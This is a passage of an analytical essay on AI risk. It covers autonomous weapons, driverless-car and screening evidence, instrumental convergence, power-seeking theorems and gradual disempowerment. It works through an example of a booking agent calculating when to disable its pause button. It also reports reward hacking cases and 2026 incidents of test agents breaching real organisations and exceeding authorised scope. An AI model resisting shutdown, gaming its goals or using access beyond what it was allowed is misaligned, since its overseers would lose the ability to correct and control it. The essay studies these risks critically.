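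Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller developed this line of argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They think the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that setting standards for how often weapons may fail is a public duty, as engineers do for bridges. Their answer deals well with the philosophical gap, provided somebody sets the standards and tests the weapons against them.

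The legal gap is harder to close. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If a soldier massacres prisoners, a court can convict him, and also his commander if she knew or should have known and did nothing. If a machine kills them by mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Her state can still owe compensation, but nobody goes to prison. Legislators could change this by making it an offence to launch a weapon without adequate testing, so the gap comes from how people wrote the law rather than from anything inside the machine.

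### Being killed by a machine

Christof Heyns, who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made a different objection in a 2013 report and in later articles. He argued that a person facing death is entitled to have another human being consider whether to kill him. A machine can only match him to a category, so even a lawful and perfectly accurate strike would treat him as an object. This is the most important of the arguments about weapons that rest on what machines can't do, because it is about full understanding, and better recognition wouldn't answer it.

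Most people who die in war were never considered as people by whoever killed them. A gunner 20 kilometres away doesn't think about the men under his shells, and a bomber crew may know only a set of coordinates. If dignity requires that consideration, it rules out most modern weapons as well as autonomous ones. Amanda Sharkey, who has reviewed the arguments about dignity, thinks campaigners shouldn't rely on it alone, partly because people mean so many different things by it.

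According to WGCU, human rights groups warn that someone could program a swarm of drones to kill everyone carrying a poster or speaking a certain language. A government can already order soldiers to fire on a crowd, but it needs enough of them to obey, and soldiers have sometimes refused. The drones would have the functional understanding to find the protesters, but nothing that could make them refuse. If they cared about the victims, that would clearly make a difference. A developer could train the software to reject such orders, but a government that meant to give them wouldn't buy that software.

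Machines that kill pose a distinct risk because they can recognise people, which a minefield can't, and because no one is there to refuse an order, as a human soldier might. Soldiers often obey terrible orders, so the chance that they will refuse is an unreliable protection, but it has saved lives.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the comparison with soldiers favours the machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot can hold its fire until it is sure, because it needn't fear for its life, and that it won't take revenge for a dead friend. He pointed to a survey of American troops in Iraq in which about 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. A 2018 United States paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, likewise argued that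 such technology could reduce civilian casualties.

This could be right, and anyone who cares mainly about civilian lives would then have to take it very seriously. But the effect on total civilian deaths also depends on how armies use the improvement. If a system halves civilian deaths per strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half.

### What states have agreed

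The law of war forbids attacks that don't distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever the weapon. The United States said in its 2024 submission to the UN that this law "already provides the applicable framework" and that states should spell out how it applies to autonomous weapons. At expert talks in March 2026, several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that American delegates resisted such fixed thresholds. The United States later proposed spending five years writing non-binding guidelines. *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian summary of a Newsweek report, says Washington argues that states can adopt and update guidelines faster than a treaty.

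The Red Cross says existing law doesn't adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. It wants a treaty that bans those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people directly, as Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* explains. The treaty would restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people wouldn't cover a Harpy that attacked only radars, but it would forbid the drone over the district, however well the drone distinguished fighters from civilians.

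Russia's objections have mostly been about procedure. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that Russia voted against a UN resolution on these weapons in 2023, and that its delegate said the text undermined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where an expert group was already discussing the subject. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Russia and the United States had asked for late changes and deletions to the experts' draft. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) says that diplomats were still arguing over the section on human judgment and control.

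On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China. The committee's vote had no legal force, and the decision belonged to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva three weeks later. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Before dawn on 21 November, the conference agreed to give experts two years to develop an instrument. A News reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding.

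Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Red Cross's view seems closer to the truth, because several of the states developing the weapons voted against the October resolution, and each can still veto the result in 2028.

The other states could write a treaty without them, as many did with landmines in 1997, but it would bind only the states that joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

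### Decisions that save lives

Driverless cars also make decisions that can kill people, too quickly for anyone to approve them, and the evidence about them is far better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares cars with no driver to human drivers in the same areas of four American cities. The driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 85 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

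The researchers worked for Waymo, which runs the cars, though the study was peer reviewed. Insurance claims provide a partial check. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 2 bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Claims leave out many crashes that were clearly someone else's fault, so the two studies measure slightly different things, but Waymo's cars did better than human drivers in both.

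Neither result shows directly that the cars prevent deaths. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so the average for 56.7 million miles is only 0.7 deaths. A fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death before chance became an unlikely explanation. The cars probably do save lives, given how many fewer serious injuries they caused.

The cars can also fail in ways that a driver probably wouldn't. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, another company. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over, as it did after such collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. A driver who knew he had just hit someone would have looked for her before moving. A driverless fleet can carry this distinct risk and still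 be much safer than the drivers it replaces.

Medical researchers can test software in randomised trials. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every X-ray. In the MASAI trial, which involved more than 105,000 women, software scored the X-rays of a randomly chosen half for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 women in the other, or about one extra cancer for every 700 women. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other.

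Some cancers would never have harmed the patient, so finding more isn't necessarily good. A better test is how many women were diagnosed between screenings, since those are often dangerous cancers that the screening missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could easily be chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the software did much harm by sending fewer X-rays to a second reader. The trial didn't measure deaths. A radiologist made every diagnosis, so the result supports letting a machine decide how much attention each X-ray gets, but doesn't show that a machine could make the diagnosis alone.

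These results support Arkin's general idea that machines can be more careful than people, but they don't transfer easily to war. Waymo has to report its crashes, and the distance its cars have driven is public. Armies rarely publish how many people their systems marked or how many of those were civilians, so outsiders can't work out an error rate. An enemy can also study the software in order to fool it, which isn't a problem with pedestrians or tumours. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about military AI, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how eight marines tested a system that had learned to spot people walking. All of them reached it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up to it dressed as a fir tree.

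## AI systems that pursue goals against human wishes

The most serious fear about AI is that a system could work towards something its owners oppose, and that they could no longer correct or stop it. This differs from an army drone that kills the wrong people, which is still working for the army that launched it, though badly. Norbert Wiener worried in 1960 that people might not switch a machine off in time. The modern argument, which in its extreme version ends with everyone dying, adds a reason why the machine might prevent people from switching it off.

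The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot whose goal is to play chess would, unless its designers took special precautions, resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It wouldn't need a survival instinct to resist being turned off, because a robot that is off can't play chess, as Omohundro points out in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains why the robot would acquire resources. It needs computing power, and it could spend money on chess books and tutors.

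In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things improve an agent's chances of reaching almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping the same goals, getting smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

### The premises

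| Premise | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|
| Training gives a system goals that its developers didn't intend | Learned behaviour |
| Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody interrupting | Nothing |
| A system that understands its situation can see this | Functional understanding |
| A system that can act can make use of it | Deciding, and the means to act |
| A sufficiently capable system would prevail over people, in the extreme case by killing everyone | Both understanding and deciding, to a very high degree |

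*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples of two ways that AI systems can develop unintended goals. First, developers may reward something that isn't quite what they want. One simulated agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Second, the reward may be fine, but the system may learn a different goal that worked just as well in training. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

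The premise about resources and interruptions is a claim about goals and the world, so it applies even to a chess robot too simple to know that it has an off switch. None of the premises requires full understanding, but a system needs functional understanding of the switch and the people who might use it to recognize that being switched off could stop it from reaching its goal. To act on this, it also has to decide to protect itself, since nobody tells it to.

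### A night of bookings

Suppose the doctors' practice tells its agent to fill as many appointments as it can by morning. The agent fills ten an hour and has six hours left. The manager has noticed some odd bookings, and there is a 30 per cent chance that she will pause the agent now for the rest of the night. If it leaves the pause button alone, it can expect to fill 0.7 × 60 = 42 appointments. If it first spends half an hour changing the settings so that the button doesn't work, it loses five bookings and fills 55.

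With $N$ bookings still to make, a chance $q$ of a pause and a cost of $c$ bookings to prevent it, the stated goal favours preventing the pause whenever

$$qN > c$$

Here $qN$ is 18 and $c$ is 5. Disabling the button is the better choice if the chance of a pause is above about 8 per cent.

The agent isn't hostile to the manager. The pause sets back the agent's goal because that goal counts bookings but not her right to change her mind. With only ten bookings left, $qN$ would be 3 and the agent would do better to leave the button alone. It would also leave the button alone if it didn't know what the button was for or couldn't access the settings.

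The practice could change the agent's goal. A penalty of 20 bookings for disabling the button would cut the value of doing so from 55 to 35, which is less than 42. But the agent could avoid a pause in other ways, such as hiding the odd bookings from the manager, and somebody would have to anticipate all of them. The practice could instead credit a paused agent with the 60 bookings it would otherwise have made, so that it loses nothing by being paused. If the credit were 70, though, the agent would do best by getting itself paused, perhaps by making an odd booking on purpose. Nate Soares and colleagues studied proposals of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and didn't find one that fully worked.

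A real agent built on a language model may not behave like this, because it doesn't simply maximise a count and its training text includes a great deal about how employees treat their managers. The example shows that an ordinary goal can give a system a reason to resist interruption, but whether the system acts on it depends on what else it has learned.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

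Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent such a reason. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in simplified worlds where each state has a reward and actions move the agent between states. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent in a hallway can either switch itself off or enter one of three rooms, and its choice is permanent. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. Being off has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible arrangements. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its reward enters a room. If there were 99 rooms, it would enter a room in 99 per cent of the arrangements.

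The theorem generalises this count. If one choice leads to a larger set of lasting outcomes than another, and the two sets are suitably alike, then whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of shuffling them favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player can't go anywhere else. This is true even if the rewards are nothing like the game's real score.

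They define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is how much it values later rewards relative to earlier ones. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, and averages over the rewards the world might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two rooms has a power of 0.67, because the better of two random rewards is higher on average than a single one.

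The theorem assumes a world with a limited number of states and an agent that can see all of them and acts perfectly. The shutdown result also assumes that only the long-run average reward matters. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that systems trained on complicated tasks are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of random ones. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption of perfect action and extends the result to many kinds of decision-maker that someone can direct toward different outcomes by changing a setting.

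### Objections to counting goals

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that we can't predict how a real agent will behave by shuffling its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but his upbringing made those swapped values very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would make far more of the shuffles favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Training could make harmful goals unlikely in an AI in the same way.

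He also asks us to replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the hallway still has three rooms, 100 of the 103 outcomes are in Dreamland, so the same count predicts that the agent will almost certainly go there. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make an AI harmless. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is no different from being off, counting outcomes doesn't predict what it would do about the off switch either. This is a very strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast.

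In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random, and asks what she would probably do if she were rational. He finds that she would lean slightly towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. For example, if she can take only one of five prizes, offered one a day, she will probably pass up the first, because there is only a one in five chance that it is her favourite.

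None of these tendencies is a drive to survive or to gather resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. A tendency to prefer more choices makes her more likely to play. Becoming smarter would leave more to chance, because she can't predict what her smarter self would do. And if all she wants is to bring someone milk from the shop as soon as possible, taking over the world would only slow her down. Gallow concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's fear weakly at best. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes part of what he concedes, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

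These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that almost any goal leads to a struggle for power. They weaken the booking example less, because it doesn't assume a randomly chosen goal. Companies train agents to get measurable results on long tasks, and interruptions make those results harder to get. Training also gives agents a lot of information about what people would object to. To find out which influence is stronger, we have to look at real systems.

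### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The argument for existential risk from AI depends on a third claim, that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

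The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test its drugs faster. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which refused, citing a wish to save lives and not cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad thinks that systems with a good grasp of morality are much less likely to take an instruction so literally, and that no known case of a misplaced goal comes close to what the argument requires.

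His test of GPT-4o is weak evidence, since a model may give the right answer in conversation and still do something else as an agent. Similarly, GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it. His general point is stronger, because many of the best-known examples of misplaced goals come from very simple agents, and a language model understands far better what people mean.

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might have reason to eliminate people because they could threaten its plans, and because their bodies and surroundings are made of useful material. But AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply. A system that killed everyone before machines could supply these would soon stop running. So an AI that killed everyone would either have prepared for a long time without anyone stopping it, or have failed to plan very far ahead. Taking control while keeping people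 alive seems much easier.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to put a number on the whole argument in 2021. He considered six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents (65 per cent).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
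- Building ones with the right goals is much harder than building ones with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
- Some of the latter seek power over people in high-impact ways (65 per cent).
- The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power (40 per cent).
- That is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplied together, these give

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

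Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The incentives clearly exist now, and if powerful agents were also certain, his other original numbers would give about 10 per cent. Thorstad disputes the third and fourth claims. Giving those claims 10 per cent each and keeping the rest of Carlsmith's original numbers would give about 0.2 per cent. The calculation is useful for identifying exactly where people disagree, but its numbers are judgments.

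### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that later that month Anthropic disclosed similar cases from tests going back to April.

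METR thought that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked. If so, this is good evidence that agents can adopt an aim that nobody gave them, and that their developers would have forbidden, as a means to a good score. It is much weaker evidence that they were seeking power or anything that would have lasted beyond the test.

Faulty set-ups also played a large part. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and had failed to keep them apart. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so its models could reach real organisations. An agent that assumes everything it can reach is part of the exercise has misunderstood its situation rather than defied anyone, and better understanding might have prevented the mistake. But the companies' mistakes do more to explain how the agents got out than why so many joined in. Developers will also make mistakes outside tests, so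 a system that depends on every barrier working isn't very safe.

In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A system can exceed its scope without a hidden plan, either because it misunderstands the limits or because training has rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of them. People were still in control in this case, since OpenAI found the problem before the release and could cancel it.

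People have also lost control of ordinary software. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet far faster than he intended and reached an estimated 6,000 computers. But the Morris worm had a few fixed methods of breaking in, and programmers could block those methods once they understood them. An AI agent can try something new when a method fails. Human hackers can do that too, but anyone who wanted 700 of them would have to recruit them, and some might refuse or call the police. The risk from a system that resists correction is therefore distinct, because it depends on the system's ability to understand and decide, and because one developer can run hundreds of copies at once. The 2026 incidents show that the parts of this risk exist, though none of them comes close to a lasting loss of control.

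### AI that explains but does not act

Gallow asks in passing why a very intelligent machine would need to want anything. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has built a research programme on a similar idea. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals in the world and no means of pursuing any. They treat deciding as the source of the danger, so they think a machine could safely understand far more than people do as long as it didn't act.

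The system would have two parts. One would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions. The second part wouldn't rely on the most likely theory alone. It would take all the theories into account, in proportion to how probable each one is:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{theory})\, P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data})$$

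This matters most when a system like this checks what an agent plans to do. Suppose the booking agent wants to cancel a stranger's diabetes check. One theory, with a probability of 70 per cent, is that the patient will simply rebook, and then the chance of serious harm is 1 per cent. The other is that he has trouble using the phone and will go without, and then it is 11 per cent. The overall chance of harm is

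$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.11 = 0.04$$

If the practice blocks any action with more than a 2 per cent chance of serious harm, the agent cannot cancel the appointment. A checker that used only the more likely theory would have allowed the cancellation.

A good predictor can easily be turned into an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to fill the most appointments, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A programmer could automate this in an afternoon, and businesses have a commercial reason to do it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, partly because systems that act don't have to wait for a person.

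Bengio and colleagues accept that people could misuse a Scientist AI by building it into a loop that pursues a goal. They reply that the goal would come from whoever built the loop, and that laws and access controls can apply to that person. They also want to use the Scientist AI to check other companies' agents, so it needn't replace agents to be useful. A predictor might also learn to give answers that make themselves come true, just as a bank's forecast of its own collapse could cause the collapse. To prevent this, they would train it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

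The reply about misuse is reasonable, but it replaces a problem about machines with one about people, who would then have a very powerful adviser. The proposal also depends on someone defining harm well enough for the checker to recognise it, which is as hard as defining every way to avoid a pause. Even so, it is one of the few proposals that would keep most of the benefits of machine understanding while removing the step on which the argument for loss of control most depends. It is not yet known whether such a system can match ordinary language models.

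### How far experts disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, concluded in February that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. The July incidents, which came after the report, fit its description of systems with some of the necessary abilities but not all.

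On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper about the speed of AI progress. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), some of its tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. If AI speeds up AI research this much, developers will have less time to notice an unintended goal before the next, more capable system inherits it. Pachocki and Clark help to run two of the leading AI companies, so some people within the industry share its critics' worry.

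Among the more alarmed writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object that the book's reasoning is speculative, and that developers' failure to understand how a model works doesn't prove that the model has a strategy of its own. That is correct, though the same lack of understanding also makes it hard to show that a model is safe. They also report that, in the survey of AI researchers that *Nexus* cites, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The figure depended on the wording of the question, which suggests that many of the answers weren't firm beliefs.

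Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that AI agents have already been seen to change their goals, and that humanity faces an existential threat if an AI replaces its assigned goal with a harmful one. Their argument doesn't address whether such an AI could overcome human opposition. It is a decent reason for the human oversight they call for, but a poor basis for estimating the chance of extinction.

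Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, which humans got from evolution. This is a good objection to the idea that AI will have human ambitions, but not to Omohundro's argument, in which a chess-playing robot resists being turned off only because it can't play chess when it is off.

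Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Authors often compared AI with a human rival, and some tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, but they seldom discussed who would own the systems or what infrastructure the systems would run on. The criticism about consciousness is fair, because the argument for existential risk doesn't require machines to be conscious. But Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, before most of the evidence about agents existed. They also left out books and blogs, where they say most of this debate takes place, so their findings apply more to the academic literature than to the best version of the argument.

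Some critics see talk of uncontrollable AI as a political manoeuvre. A company that warns that its product might end the world is also advertising the product's power. It may prefer lawmakers to think about superintelligence in 2040 rather than about its monopoly, or about police using its software on vulnerable people today. These are good reasons to be suspicious of the people giving the warning, but the warning can still be true. It is also hard to see what OpenAI gained by shelving a product it was about to sell, unless it expected the product to cause trouble.

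The critics make a stronger argument when they say that attention and money are limited. But for AI agents, the two concerns often require the same work. The same software can test whether a booking agent interferes with the pause button and whether it interferes with a diabetic patient's appointment.

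## How many separate delegations can add up to a loss of collective control

A doctors' practice could lose control of its booking agent even if the agent never interfered with the pause button. After a few years, the practice might have no receptionists left who could run the calendar, so nobody would dare to pause the agent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could end up in this position, even if no AI system resisted anyone and each did what its owner asked. People would stop being needed in one role after another, until they could no longer steer the economy, the culture or the state they lived in.

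### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence, which comes from institutions always having needed them to function. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and farmers and cafés supply it because people can pay. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. About 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, a share that has changed little in over a century. If AI does the work instead, the money goes first to whoever owns the AI.

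That could leave people richer or poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If AI makes the economy grow tenfold while the workers' share falls to 10 per cent, they receive 100 units. They can buy more than before but have much less say in what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If the economy only triples, a 10 per cent share gives them 30 units, half of what they had. In the worst case, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

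States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies could also become less responsive, and if machines did the policing too, it would no longer need officers who might refuse an order.

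Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a government's growing financial independence, though Norway's government still needs citizens to staff its army and ministries.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers eventually had too few left to spread it, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most material, an idea could spread even if people got nothing from it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions can now make other companies' models behave like it.

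Sydney is the weakest of the three cases because its spread still depended on people finding it fascinating and writing about it.

### How one loss leads to another

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. People could then buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Voters could demand more control over the state in return, but AI might increasingly shape the beliefs behind those demands. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

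Kulveit and colleagues therefore reject the hope that economy, state and culture will keep one another in check. The links between them can carry harmful influence as easily as good influence. But the tobacco example also supports the opposite conclusion, because the links eventually worked in the public's favour, though far too slowly. Public opinion turned against the companies, and governments taxed cigarettes and banned smoking in many places.

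### Two banks

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is the main reason people would keep handing over decisions even if the overall result was bad for them.

Suppose two banks share 10,000 borrowers a year. Each employs loan officers, who cost £200 per loan, and makes £300 profit on each loan. An AI system could make the decisions for £20 per loan. If one bank switches, it can cut its price by £80 and make £400 profit on each loan. Say this wins it 8,000 borrowers. If both switch, competition forces them to pass on the whole £180 saving, and they split the market again.

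| | Bank B keeps its loan officers | Bank B switches to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps its loan officers | A £1.5m, B £1.5m | A £0.6m, B £3.2m |
| Bank A switches to AI | A £3.2m, B £0.6m | A £1.5m, B £1.5m |

Bank A earns more by replacing its loan officers with AI whatever Bank B does, and the same is true for Bank B. Once both have done so, their profits are the same as before, but neither has loan officers. A manager who thinks a person should listen to applicants can't be the only one to keep loan officers without losing most of her customers.

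Borrowers gain £180 each, but the banks no longer spend £2 million a year on loan officers. Much of that money was wages, which the officers spent in local shops and paid tax on. An applicant with a good explanation for two late payments may also find nobody at either bank to hear it.

A law could change the result by requiring both banks to let a loan officer review contested decisions. Neither would then lose customers by offering reviews. If one applicant in twenty asked for a review, reviews would cost an average of £10 per application, so borrowers would keep most of the saving. Governments have stopped harmful competition like this before, for example by limiting child labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more valuable delegation becomes, the harder companies will work to get round such rules, and that countries without them may outcompete the rest. Those pressures make regulation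 harder, but a bank can't easily avoid the laws of the country where it lends.

### Why the argument needs AI that decides

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, often for better pay. Power looms replaced weavers, but someone still had to decide which cloth to make and how to run the mill. An AI system that can also make those decisions can compete for the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

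This makes gradual disempowerment more plausible as a distinct risk than most harms from automation. It requires machines to have functional understanding and make decisions, but not to have goals of their own. Ordinary software couldn't cause it, because it leaves too much for people to do. Replacing workers with other people couldn't cause it either, because the replacements would still earn, vote and sometimes refuse orders.

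However, the argument requires machines that can do nearly everything important at least as well as people and more cheaply, not just machines that can make some decisions. If electricity grids still needed human engineers, a strike by those engineers would give people considerable influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still essential, much of the pressure that keeps institutions responsive would remain.

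It is also uncertain whether people who lose influence would go on to lose everything. Children and most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that working people want this and pay for it. That is a reasonable reply, but it also implies that people can live well on resources they didn't earn, provided that whoever controls those resources cares about them or is legally required to support them.

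### What can be measured

Anthropic (2026) said in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, a figure for August that was up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. AI research is unusually easy to hand over to AI, because so much of it is software written by people who build these systems. Even if the rise is accurate, it is weak evidence of how soon banks or ministries will delegate as much of their work to AI.

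Ordinary companies are moving more slowly. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. According to US Census figures in *Unmitigated?*, AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33 to 42 per cent between January and August 2026, while the figure for all businesses was 22 per cent.

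None of these figures measures how many decisions people have stopped making. A company counts as an adopter whether its agent summarises meetings or chooses its suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

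Expert opinion is the best available substitute for such data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

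Loss of human agency was one of the 24 risks, and 127 of the experts claimed expertise in it. It wasn't among the five most severe. In a scenario where governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, only five risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and loss of human agency wasn't one of them. All 24 had at least a 5 per cent chance, so the experts' average for this risk must have been between 5 and 10 per cent.

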